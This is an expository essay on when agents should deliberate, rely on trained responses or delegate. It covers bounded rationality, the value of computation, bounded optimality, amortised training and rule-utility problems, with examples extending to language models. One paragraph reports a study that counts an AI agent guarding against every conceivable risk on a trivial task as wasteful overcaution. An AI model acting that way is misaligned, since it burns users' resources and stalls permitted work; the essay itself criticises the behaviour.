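# When a capable agent should think and when it should delegate: the economics of deliberation, and what they imply for advanced AI

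## Deliberation, trained responses and delegation

Thinking takes time, energy and money, so any agent, whether a person, an animal, a company or a computer program, must decide how much to think before acting. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this choice since the 1950s, mostly under the names bounded rationality (rational choice by agents with limited powers of calculation) and metareasoning (deciding what to think about, how and for how long). AI engineers now face it routinely, because each time a system thinks before answering, the computation costs money.

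A commuter can choose her route to work in three ways. On the first morning of a new job, she may compare two train lines and a bus on a map and guess at the walk from each station. This is *deliberation*, which means working out an answer when it is needed, by comparing options or reasoning in steps. By the third week, she takes the train without thinking about the route. This is a *trained response*, an answer that comes directly from earlier learning, with no comparison of options at the time. Habits and reflexes are familiar examples. She could also type the address into a navigation app and follow its directions. This is *delegation*, which means handing a task to another system, usually one that uses fewer resources or is more specialised, and using the result.

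Deliberation takes up time and attention mainly at the moment of choice, when they could be used for something else, and the answer may come too late. In an example from an essay on the science website Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. A trained response takes almost no time or effort when it is needed, but it has to be learned beforehand, and it goes wrong if the world has changed since or if the learning stopped too soon. Delegation requires a fee, time to explain the task, and some checking. Its errors are also harder to notice, since the person who delegated the task did not do the work.

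*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses a strike on the London Underground to measure how much time commuters can lose by keeping to a habitual route. On 5 and 6 February 2014, 171 of the 270 stations closed for at least part of the strike. Using travel-card records from the surrounding weeks, the three economists identified people who had travelled in the morning rush on every ordinary working day of the period, and looked at which route each took once the stations had reopened. About one in 20 of the affected commuters stayed with their new route, according to the University of Cambridge, and the time they went on to save outweighed the time that all the commuters lost during the strike. They could have tried the better route on any earlier morning. The Tube map partly explains why they hadn't, since distances on it bear little relation to distances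 on the ground, and commuters switched more often in the areas where it distorts most. The other 19 in 20 are harder to interpret, because some presumably had the best route already and some may have gone back to a poor one.

Habit covers much more than commuting. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing and how much of it was habitual. Habit triggered 65% of the behaviours and helped people carry out 88%, while 76% matched what the person intended. These are self-reports, and people may not report their automatic behaviour accurately, so the exact percentages deserve only moderate trust. The distinction between starting a behaviour and carrying it out seems more useful than the numbers. Someone can think hard about whether to cycle today and then cycle the whole way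 by habit, and whether that is one deliberate decision or several hundred habitual ones depends on how finely one counts. Habit also doesn't usually work against intention. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and intended.

### Simon, Good and the cost of thinking

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent gives every possible outcome a probability and a value, or utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the values weighted by the probabilities. The theory leaves out the effort of calculating this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 draft in which Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory,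 she must compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later helped to found AI research, had approached the problem through psychology. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that limits on computing capacity belong among the constraints of a decision, just as an animal's top running speed does. His example is a man selling a house who counts any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, Simon pointed out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before he sees the next. Stopping at the first option that is good enough later became known as *satisficing*.

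The method can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon tried a version of it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. He got the number of lines to examine below 100 by looking only for clearly won positions and moves that might lead to them. The player also doesn't have to estimate how much time and effort more thinking would take. But someone still has to decide what counts as good enough, and setting that level well is a problem of the same kind.

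I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, kept the idea of maximising but included the cost of thinking. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his 1971 definition of what he named type II rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, points to similar work by Good from 1950 and 1952. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Such a program is worthless under Good's definition, even though it would be flawless if thinking time didn't matter.

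Some apparent laziness can also be rational by Good's accounting. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older staff who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newcomers did. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, show how this can be rational: a person whose present plan is acceptable may judge that a careful comparison would take more effort than it is likely to be worth, while a newcomer has to compare plans anyway. Not every habit can be defended this way. In the published version of the Tube study, Larcom and colleagues conclude that search costs are unlikely, on their own, to explain why commuters stayed on poor routes, so the commuters seem to have experimented too little even by Good's standard.

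Simon and Good did not quite agree, and Simon's own view changed. In 1976 he too wrote of finding the best decision "net of computational costs". By 1991, Icard reports, he denied that bounded rationality had anything to do with optimisation, because the mind's solutions to hard problems tend to be somewhat arbitrary. Much of AI theory followed Good, since an engineer can at least try to compare a program with others that the same machine could run.

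The same accounting applies to delegation. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe whose combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone would pay for them because they cut the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, a person who delegates often gets the benefit of computation that somebody else has done, without learning any new fact about the matter itself.

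### How a language model spends computation

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. To get the next token, the program runs the text so far through a neural network, which is a fixed series of arithmetic steps. These steps depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training. Each run is called a *pass* and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and begins another pass.

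For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter in use, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, and a model with 10 billion needs a tenth of that. (Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and then only those count.) Longer texts need more computation because each additional token requires another pass through the model. With very long texts, the computation grows faster than the length, since each pass has to take account of everything before it.

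A single pass takes the same number of steps whether the question is easy or hard. If a user asks for 17 times 24 and wants only the number, the model has just a pass or two to compute it. If it can first write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, it gets several dozen passes, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Such text, written before the answer, is called *written reasoning* or chain of thought. On hard problems it can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

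The commuter's three options correspond roughly to a model's. A model that answers immediately gives a trained response, one that writes its way to an answer deliberates, and one that passes the task to a calculator, a search engine or a smaller model delegates. The correspondence is only rough because the network might also compare options within a single pass, where no user would see it, and because each token of written reasoning comes out of one pass. Deliberation here is therefore made of trained responses, much as the cyclist's considered trip is made of habitual movements.

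Deliberating on everything would be a mistake for a machine too. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) applies the idea of bounded rationality to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. It treats an agent that rules out every conceivable risk on a trivial task as irrational rather than careful. The paper compares the resources an agent used with the least that would have done the job, so using five times as much as necessary is a measurable fault. It adds that avoiding waste does not mean always doing less, because some tasks are hard.

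All of this computation happens when a model is used. Training happens earlier and takes about three times as much computation per token, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes around 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as many as the same model would later use to produce 30 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Developers do this computation once and spread it over every later use, which theorists call amortised optimisation. Training can also lead to more deliberation in use, because developers train models to produce better written reasoning.

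### Three meanings of "explicit reasoning"

People who argue about whether advanced AI will "reason explicitly" often mean different things. They may mean written reasoning, the text just described. They may mean *internal search*, in which the system internally examines possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. Or they may mean reasoning about one's own *final goals*, the things an agent wants for their own sake.

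An agent can reason in writing, compare courses of action, or reconsider its goals without doing the other two. A language model that adds up a restaurant bill line by line produces written reasoning, but it does not compare courses of action or reconsider its goals. A conventional chess program searches through millions of positions before it moves, but it writes no argument for the move and cannot evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. The clearest case of reconsidering goals is human, such as a woman on a walk who wonders whether she still cares about the career she wanted at twenty. She writes nothing down and may not yet be weighing any particular step.

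An observer can read a system's written reasoning, although it may not give the real causes of the answer. Internal search leaves no such record unless the designers build one in. A count of reasoning tokens doesn't measure how often a system considers its goals, because the system could write thousands of tokens on every task without mentioning its ultimate goals.

### Less deliberation, or more?

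Greater capability can lead an agent to deliberate less or more, as a bet described by Halpern and Pass helps show. A person sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Without a computer, most people would pass on all but the simple numbers, and which numbers are simple depends on the person. If the number is 91, a schoolchild has to try some divisions, while a number theorist remembers that it is 7 times 13. If it has six digits, the child passes and the theorist starts dividing. Skill has replaced deliberation with a trained response in the first case and made deliberation worth starting in the second, so whether the theorist deliberates more or less overall depends on which numbers come up.

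Icard cites philosophers who hold that deliberation exists only because resources are limited, and that it would be a waste of time for an agent with unlimited resources. No real system has unlimited resources, and extra computing power does not make every problem solvable in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency case by case involves a 43-digit number of cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Better methods can avoid much of that work, as Simon's did in chess, but someone, or some earlier training, has to find them.

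How much a system deliberates also depends on whether one counts decisions or computation. Suppose an AI system handles 100 requests, answers 95 of them directly in 200 tokens each, and spends 20,000 tokens of written reasoning on each of the other five. It deliberates on only 5% of its requests, but those five account for 100,000 of its 119,000 tokens, or 84% of its computation if every token takes the same amount of computation.

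## Theory: when one more step of thinking is worth its cost

Good wanted agents to count the cost of thinking, but an agent that tries to do so has to judge, before it has a thought, whether the thought will be worth having. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way to do this. They treated each step of thinking as an action with a price. Since a calculation changes nothing in the outside world, its benefit has to come from the better choice that it may lead to. The net benefit is the *value of computation*:

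value of a step = expected utility of the option chosen after the step − expected utility of the option preferred now − cost of the step

Suppose option A is worth 10, while option B is worth 20 with probability 0.2 and 5 otherwise. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that has to choose at once takes A. Now suppose a calculation would reveal B's value. The agent would switch to B and get 20 one time in five, and otherwise keep A and get 10, for an average of 12. That is 2 more than it would get without the calculation, so the calculation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

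If B could only be worth 7 or 9, the same calculation would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A whatever the result. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes Russell and Wefald's account, lists two cases in which computation is no use: when it takes more time than the gain is worth, and when it cannot make a difference. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to justify thinking. An agent with no idea whether B is worth 0 or 9 should just take A. Thinking is most useful when the options look close and another step could greatly change the estimated value of one of them.

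The value of thinking about an option also depends on what else is available. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with a gamble worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a safer option worth 0.25 or 1.75, all with even odds. Finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the only other choice is worth 0, the agent should investigate the gamble, because it would take the safer option over 0 even if that option were worth only 0.25. If the other choice is worth 1, the agent should investigate the safer option, because it would reject that option if it turned out to be worth 0.25. So an agent can't give each possible thought a fixed score and work down the list.

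Hay and colleagues trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson applied the existing theory of the value of information to computation, and Good independently suggested controlling a chess program's search in the same way. Russell and Wefald later worked the idea out in detail and used it in a program that played Othello. More recently, researchers have based training rewards for language models on it.

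### Steps that matter only together

The simplest form of the formula calculates the value of a single step by assuming that the agent must act straight afterwards. This gives the wrong answer when no single step can change the choice but two can. Let A be worth 10 again, and let B's value be the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 6. Finding out either part reduces the payoff by 0.1. B is worth 6 on average. If one part turns out to be 6, the average rises to 9, still less than 10. A single step therefore has no value, and an agent that judges steps one at a time takes A at once. But one time in four both parts are 6, and B is worth 12.

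A step of thinking that looks useless can be the best one to start with. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a robot that comes to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase earns 2, jumping over a hole earns 1 and walking away earns 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it has to be certain what the gap is before it goes down or jumps.

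The robot has three tests. It can check whether it is indoors, and if it is, the gap must be a staircase. It can also drop something and listen for it to land, or look for a way round the gap, but neither of these tests can identify the gap alone. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, but if it has time for two, it should drop something first. If it hears a sound, the gap isn't a canyon, and checking whether it is indoors may then confirm a staircase. If it hears nothing, the gap isn't a staircase, and finding a way round would confirm a hole. This plan yields 5/12 on average, while plans that begin with another test yield at most 1/3.

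Hay and colleagues repair the formula by treating thinking as a sequence of decisions, which mathematicians call a Markov decision process. At each point, the agent can either run another computation, which changes what it believes, or stop and take the option that looks best. We can solve this problem by working backwards from the end. In the example with two parts, each computation subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff. An agent that has found one part to be 6 can stop with 10, or it can compute again for an even chance of getting 12 instead of 10, which averages 10.9 after the subtraction. An agent that has found a 0 should stop, because B can no longer beat A. The first computation, which seemed worthless, therefore gives an even chance of 10.9 or 10. After subtracting 0.1, that averages 10.35, which is 0.35 more than the agent would get by stopping immediately.

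*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation as the expected improvement from taking a step and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of that step and all the steps that follow.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends more thinking, the best policy also thinks, so the rule's typical error is to stop too early. They also prove that the average number of steps the best policy takes is at most the value of learning everything at once, divided by the cost of a step. In the example, this limit is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or five steps, and the best policy takes one and a half on average.

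In a particular case, though, there may be no limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. The agent doesn't know which, but it can simulate the second option with little computation. Whenever the simulations have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent knows no more than it did at the start and has the same reason to continue. It will stop with probability one, but an unlucky run can use computation worth more than the decision itself. Stopping wouldn't recover that computation, so continuing can still be right.

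Working backwards through every possible sequence of thoughts is seldom practical, so the four researchers also tried rules that need less computation. One rule evaluates any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time. On problems with 25 options, it clearly beat the one-step rule, which soon got stuck because no single simulation could change its choice. The researchers also modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to use the estimated value of information to pick which moves to simulate, stop when another simulation was worth too little, and save the rest of its allowance for later moves. On a small board, with an allowance of 10,000 simulated games per move, the modified version won 64% of its games against Pachi's standard search method. The advantage was greatest with medium allowances. With a small allowance, stopping early led to bad moves, and with a large one, the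 saved simulations added little.

The standard method came from the study of slot machines, where every trial of a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a program can simulate more of the moves that seem poor.

### Protos: when to stop inferring and act

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied the value of computation to medical emergencies as part of Stanford's Protos project. Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator quickly or her heart may stop. If the problem is mild, the ventilator could do harm, since weaning an older patient off it can take a long time and she might catch pneumonia meanwhile. Doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure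 is above a certain threshold.

The system calculated this kind of probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. An exact answer could require solving 144 smaller problems at about 12 seconds each, or nearly half an hour on a computer of the time. But the method produced upper and lower bounds early on, then narrowed the interval between them. In a typical run, the interval halved about every 36 seconds.

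Between stretches of inference, the system estimated the value of another stretch. It could predict the next interval's width but not its position, so for each possible position within the current bounds, it calculated whether the best decision would change and how much the change would gain. It then subtracted the expected harm of the delay. The system was to stop and recommend the treatment that looked best once the result was no longer positive. Suppose a ventilator is right whenever the probability exceeds 0.4, and the bounds are 0.5 and 0.9. More inference would delay treatment without changing the decision.

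In sample cases, the estimate could cross the treatment threshold well before the inference was complete. These preliminary computer tests used estimated utilities and involved no patients, so they show that a program can do this accounting but not that it would improve care. Horvitz and colleagues also warned that the accounting could take significant time.

In a simpler model, the best time to stop thinking depends strongly on urgency. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) considers a computation that improves quickly at first and then more slowly. After *t* seconds, its answer has a value of 1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and *k* is the speed of improvement. If each second of delay reduces that value by *c*, the agent should stop when another second would add less than *c*, which happens at ln(*k*/*c*)/*k* seconds.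 With *k* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.04, it should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If *c* doubles, it should think for 2.23 seconds, for a net value of 0.02. If the loss per second is more than 0.1, it shouldn't think at all.

### The regress

An agent that estimates the value of each step of thinking spends time on the estimate. Perhaps it should first decide whether the estimate is worth making, but that decision also takes time, and so on without end.

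Horvitz and Breese deal with part of this problem. They divide an agent's time into carrying out a solution, planning how to carry it out faster, and deciding how to split time between the two. Suppose an agent needs an answer worth 0.9, and *k* is again 0.1. Without planning, this takes 23 seconds. If each second of planning adds 0.05 to *k*, the best split in their model is 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 of execution, for a total of 11.6. If a second of planning adds less than about 0.004, the agent should skip planning. Horvitz and Breese solved the equations for the best split beforehand, because choosing it could otherwise become another problem of the same kind. The agent only has to put numbers into a formula, which they treat as taking a small, fixed amount of time.

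This works when somebody already knows how much planning will help. For harder cases, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) argues that metareasoning falls short as a model of bounded rationality because penalizing the effort of choosing creates a new choice problem, which also takes effort to solve. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for a common class of planning problems. It proves that ideal metareasoning takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner, but that is still too long for an agent trying to save time. The agent also has to know how its planner would progress, and it may have to run the planner to find out. The paper therefore turns to approximations.

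Economists met the regress in another form. If people choose imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, it seems odd to assume that they choose perfectly when deciding how to choose. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) describes an agent who can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. He can choose at once, try to test the number, or buy a book of methods for testing it. He may be unsure how well any of these would work, and every way of resolving his doubts is a new option that raises doubts of its own.

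Lipman proves that, under weak conditions, there is a set of options that already contains every available way of resolving the doubts it raises. An ordinary infinite sequence of levels isn't always enough to reach this set, because a procedure can draw on all the levels and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore extends the sequence with transfinite numbers, which continue counting past all the finite numbers. Once the set is complete, the agent takes the option that seems best to him.

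The economist who builds the model works through these levels, but the agent doesn't have to, so nobody needs to think infinitely many thoughts. This answers Savage's worry that a theory with thinking costs might end in paradox. But it gives an agent little practical help, because Lipman proves that the complete set exists without showing how to construct it. He also takes the agent's impressions of the options as given, so a man who takes the $100 because he wrongly believes that testing the number is hopeless counts as choosing optimally.

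Even an agent with accurate impressions may find it too hard to choose what to think about. Conitzer and Sandholm study three such choices and show that all are at least NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

One of these choices is how to divide computing time among several tasks. Suppose a newspaper has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly what each hour of computing would save in each city. It should spend three hours on the first city and two on the second. If it had six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, where computing saves little until it has run for a long time. Tasks like the third city, which resemble option B with its two hidden parts, make the problem hard. If each hour of computing saved less than the one before, there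 would be a fast way to find the best division.

Choosing which of several options to evaluate is hard even when each evaluation takes one step and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The robot's problem, in which each test can depend on the results of earlier ones, is harder in general. It is at least as hard as finding the best strategy in a long game against chance.

These results concern finding exact answers in the worst case, so they leave room for approximate methods and for exact methods that are fast most of the time. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't mean the results as an argument against metareasoning. But the results do count against the hope that an agent could always work out the ideal amount of thought before it starts.

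### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian answer the regress by evaluating the whole program instead of each decision. Good's standard, as they read it, demands the best possible deliberation for each decision, and finding that may be harder than making the decision itself. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the average utility that program *l* earns on machine *M* in the set of environments *E* that it will face. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that *M* can run has a higher *V*.

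On this standard, thinking about thinking, or metareasoning, is part of what the program does and uses time like everything else. The best program includes some metareasoning exactly when it improves the program's results after accounting for the time it takes, so no further level of reasoning is necessary.

There is also always a program that meets the standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must get the best average results in chess tournaments against human grandmasters, though nobody knows which one.

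For simpler tasks, Russell and Subramanian can describe the best program. Their example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and must send each one to a bin before the next arrives. It can use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the next arrival time were predictable, the best choice would be the most accurate network that could finish in time. But letters arrive irregularly, so the best program runs a quick network first and then slower ones, and uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. In simulations at six letters a minute, this did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. The advantage grew as arrivals became less predictable.

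The sorter follows a fixed order and never computes whether to think longer. The order is good because somebody chose it to suit the whole stream of letters. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore use its time very well without metareasoning of its own.

Exact bounded optimality is a demanding standard because a small change to the machine could change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser one, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if there is some fixed number *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program running on a machine *k* times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant-factor differences in speed when they compare algorithms.

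The looser standard allows more general results, such as a single program that can handle any deadline without being given it in advance. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, it always does at least as well as a program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. If the deadline comes after five seconds, the faster machine has done 20 seconds' worth of work, enough to complete the runs of one, two, four and eight seconds. The eight-second run alone is longer than the five seconds the specialised program had. If an answer loses value at a steady rate instead of being due at a deadline, the general program must also be given the quality of answer that is good enough, as in Simon's satisficing. A factor of four matters little in the theory of algorithms,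 though it would matter a great deal to a company that pays for computation.

Bounded optimality moves the problem to the designer, who has to find the good program, and that search also takes computation. The definition contains no method for finding the program, and Russell and Subramanian accept that the exact standard is probably hard to reach for programs more complicated than their sorter.

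Still, the designer is usually in a better position than the agent. No letter is waiting while the designer works, and the designer can use a larger machine. The result can also be used for many decisions, since a sorter handling six letters a minute makes 8,640 a day. For the mail sorter, a standard algorithm finds the best sequence of networks without trying every combination.

A system can also do part of this work by learning from experience. Russell and Subramanian describe one that learns a decision procedure for each possible running time, estimates how good each procedure is, and then puts the procedures in the best order. They prove that, with high probability, the finished program falls short of the ideal by no more than the error in the learned procedures plus twice the error in the estimates. For suitable kinds of procedure, the number of training examples needed grows only moderately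 as the allowed error shrinks.

The proof holds only under certain conditions, and the objection regains some force where they fail. The environment has to stay the same, and the system has to know in advance how long each procedure takes and how the deadlines vary. The learning also happens outside the agent, so it takes none of the agent's time. An agent that learns on the same machine it acts with has to decide how much time to spend learning, which is again a metareasoning problem. If such an agent's program is too small to cover everything it meets, Russell and Subramanian expect it will have to keep rewriting itself as its methods become obsolete. So moving the problem to the designer helps most in stable, repetitive work and least in new situations.

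### Resource rationality and its critics

The remaining dispute is over whether, and how far, an agent's limits should affect what counts as rational. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody denies that people have limits. On the traditional view, someone with contradictory beliefs has made a mistake even if no human being could have found the contradiction, although her limits may excuse the mistake.

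Icard defends the alternative, resource rationality, on which choosing well means using finite resources rationally. On this view, Savage's bettor does nothing wrong by declining to work out the digit of pi. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because her belief about the digit can fall short of an ideal even if her way of handling the bet was the best available to her. An agent deciding what to do needs the judgement about the method, because it can't adopt a method it is unable to carry out. The ideal is still useful for measuring how much worse an agent does because of its limits.

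A habit can be a rational use of resources even if the person has never consciously weighed its advantages and disadvantages, as with the mail sorter's fixed order. Whether the habit is rational doesn't depend on how it arose. A person's habits could come from evolution, upbringing or practice, and none of these is sure to find the best one.

Icard also treats the theory as a source of hypotheses about how the mind works. *Resource-rational analysis* presents this as a research programme in which psychologists assume that the mind makes good use of limited computing power, work out what it would then do, and compare the result with what people do. The danger is that the assumption becomes impossible to refute. *The roots of rationality* warns that, without clear constraints, everything could be explained as optimal in some form. For example, one could call a commuter's decision to stay on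 a slow route for ten years optimal by supposing that looking for a better route would have been unpleasant enough.

Researchers can avoid this by estimating the costs independently, or from one set of choices, and then predicting another set. The London Tube study's judgement about search costs came close to this. Horvitz and Breese's model would allow a similar test. Once a researcher has estimated how fast a person's answers improve and what delay costs that person, the model predicts how much less the person will think if the cost doubles. The researcher can then check the prediction against measured thinking times. A failed prediction would count against the hypothesis that people meet the standard of resource rationality, but it wouldn't refute the standard itself, since people may fall short of it.

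## Theory: when to train, store or hand over an answer

Somebody worked out the mail sorter's fixed order in advance, and the sorter then used it for every letter. *Amortised optimisation* works the same way on a much larger scale, with developers training a system once and then using it many times. The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the price of a machine over the years it is in use. In *direct optimisation*, a system instead searches for the best answer to the particular case in front of it.

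Let *U*(*x*, *y*) be the value of answer *y* in situation *x*. A direct optimiser searches for the *y* with the highest *U*(*x*, *y*) and starts again for each new *x*. In amortised optimisation, a developer adjusts the parameters of a function *f* until *f*(*x*) scores well on average over many training situations. After that, the system only has to compute *f*(*x*). Its answers suit situations like those in training but may be poor in unusual ones. A direct optimiser can handle unusual situations if it has time to search and can judge each answer's value correctly.

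Suppose a developer has a program that scores a language model's answers. The model could write 50 answers to every question and submit the one with the highest score, or the developer could train the model on the scores until its first answer is usually about as good. Training takes a lot of computation once, while picking the best of 50 takes 50 times as much writing for every question.

Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, calls a choice explicitly rational if the agent calculates and compares the alternatives, and implicitly rational if the choice is the best one, however the agent came to it. His example of implicit rationality is a traveller who copies whatever a better-informed companion does. Doyle says AI designers normally aim for implicit rationality because they expect it to need less computation.

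Most capable systems combine training with search. For instance, a trained function can suggest a few promising actions, and a search can then compare them. Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, which Furcy (1999) summarises, describes how an agent can turn slow deliberation into fast rules, which they call compilation. A rough rule can supply a default answer, and a more precise one can override it if there is time. Russell and Wefald conclude that a bounded-optimal agent should contain both compiled and uncompiled ways of deciding. There doesn't seem to be a good general model of the best mix for a fixed amount of computation, but simple cases show what the best mix depends on.

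### When training pays for itself

Suppose a building firm quotes prices for new kitchens. Working out a quote from the drawings and current material prices costs 100, and for now we can assume that it is never wrong. A trained estimating program costs 1 per quote, but 2% of its quotes are wrong, and each wrong quote loses the firm 500. The program's quotes therefore cost 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 11 on average, which saves 89 per quote. If training the program costs 100,000, it pays for itself after about 1,124 quotes. In general:

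uses needed = cost of training ÷ (cost of deliberating − cost of a trained response − error rate × loss per error)

If the firm quotes for whole houses and a wrong quote loses 5,000, the program costs 1 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 101 per quote. Working the quote out costs 100, so training never pays, however many houses the firm quotes for. Training can pay only if a wrong quote loses less than 4,950.

A more accurate program makes little difference for kitchens but a large one for houses. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% reduces the number of kitchen quotes needed for the program to pay for itself from 1,124 to 1,064. For houses, the program never pays for itself at a 2% error rate, but at 1% it does so after 2,041 quotes.

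Deliberation also produces errors, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two error rates. If 1% of carefully worked-out house quotes are wrong, such a quote costs 150 on average, and even the program with a 2% error rate is worth training. In some work, especially when there is little time to think, the trained response is also more accurate, and high stakes are then a reason to train.

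The calculation holds only if the firm can keep using the program for long enough. If material prices change so much after every 1,000 quotes that the firm has to retrain the program from scratch, it will never recover the 100,000.

Gradual change is easier to handle. Suppose the program's error rate on kitchens starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point every 10,000 quotes. Frequent retraining is expensive, but infrequent retraining lets errors build up. The best interval is 20,000 quotes. Training and the additional errors then cost 5 each per quote, and the other costs bring the total to 21. If prices drift four times as fast, the firm should retrain every 10,000 quotes, and the total rises to 31. Both totals are well below 100.

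A sudden change that nobody notices is more dangerous. If the error rate jumps to 30%, each quote costs 151 on average, yet the program runs as fast as before and its output looks the same. The firm can protect itself by working out one quote in every 100 in full, which adds about 1 to the average cost and would probably reveal the problem within 1,000 quotes. So a little deliberation can be worth paying for even where the trained response is much cheaper. The deliberation has to use current information, because an estimator who works carefully from last year's price list will repeat the program's mistakes.

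### When stored answers slow a system down

The break-even rule leaves out the time a system with many stored answers spends finding the right one. Steven Minton ran into this problem in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a program that searched through possible sequences of actions to plan tasks such as stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. From its successes and failures, PRODIGY learned rules about which branches of the search to try and which to skip. But at every step, it had to test its rules to see which ones applied. In *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988), Minton pointed out that a rule is useful only if it saves more time in total than the program spends testing whether it applies.

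In *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, Francis and Ram work out when a growing set of rules does more harm than good. Suppose a search without rules visits 1,000 positions, each requiring 10 units of computation, and rules reduce that to 100 positions, saving 9,000 units. If testing one rule takes 0.1 units and the system tests every rule at each of the 100 positions, 900 rules use up the whole saving. Learning more rules eventually stops helping, because the search can't be shorter than the solution itself, while the computation needed for testing grows with every rule.

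How much a system can usefully store depends heavily on how often it searches its memory. Francis and Ram compare PRODIGY's kind of learning with case-based reasoning, in which a system looks up one similar past problem at the start and adapts its solution. If the system searches its cases only once, and the other figures stay the same, it can hold 90,000 cases before the saving disappears. Better indexing or parallel hardware would raise both limits.

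PRODIGY tracked how much time each rule saved and discarded rules that took more time to use than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's book on the system, reports that PRODIGY typically kept about 20% of its rules and became two to three times as fast, close to what handwritten rules achieved. However, according to *COMPOSER*, which presents a later learning method, PRODIGY could still end up as much as ten times slower than it was without any learned rules. PRODIGY's estimates were unreliable because it judged part of a rule's usefulness from a single example and ignored how rules affect one another.

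This problem largely doesn't arise in a neural network, because a pass takes the same number of steps however much the network has learned. It does arise when an AI agent keeps its knowledge in separate files. Some agents have libraries of *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. The agent sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the full file if it seems relevant. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) kept the useful skills in the library and added irrelevant ones. As the library grew, agents opened fewer skills or none at all. When the same models only had to pick skills from the full library, and not do the task, they still found 73.9% of the right ones. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from having to choose skills while also doing the task.

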